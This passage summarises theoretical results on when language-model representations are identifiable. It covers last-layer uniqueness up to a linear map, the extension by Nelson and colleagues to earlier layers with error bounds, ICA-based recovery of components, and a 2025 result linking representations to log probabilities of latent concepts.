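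An earlier result shows that, with unlimited data and perfect training, the last layer of a language model before its output learns the same representation every time, up to an unknown linear map. Perfect training matters because two models can make almost the same predictions, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and still have very different representations.

Nelson and colleagues extend the result to earlier layers. Suppose the network's outputs are identifiable, and the layers after the one we study stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$. Then two optimal runs have the same representation up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. The square root is 0.14 if distances change by up to 1%, and 0.46 if they change by up to 10%. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the later layers barely distort distances,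 which is hard to check in a real network.

Applying ICA to the representation can then remove the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the components undetermined. That makes the components reproducible, but they match the true latents only if the process that generated the data also nearly preserves distances. Nelson and colleagues used this approach on an ordinary autoencoder and matched or beat specialized methods at recovering the true factors of artificial datasets. In a large model of cell images, the same approach separated biological differences from differences between experimental batches.

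*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text and proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's representation is approximately a linear transformation of the log probabilities of those concepts given the context. If the concepts are independent given the context, the log probability of any combination is a sum with one term per concept. Five concepts with three possible values each then need only 11 dimensions (one of them for an overall constant), compared with up to 243 if they are dependent. But the linear transformation is unknown, so the theorem doesn't identify which direction corresponds to which concept.
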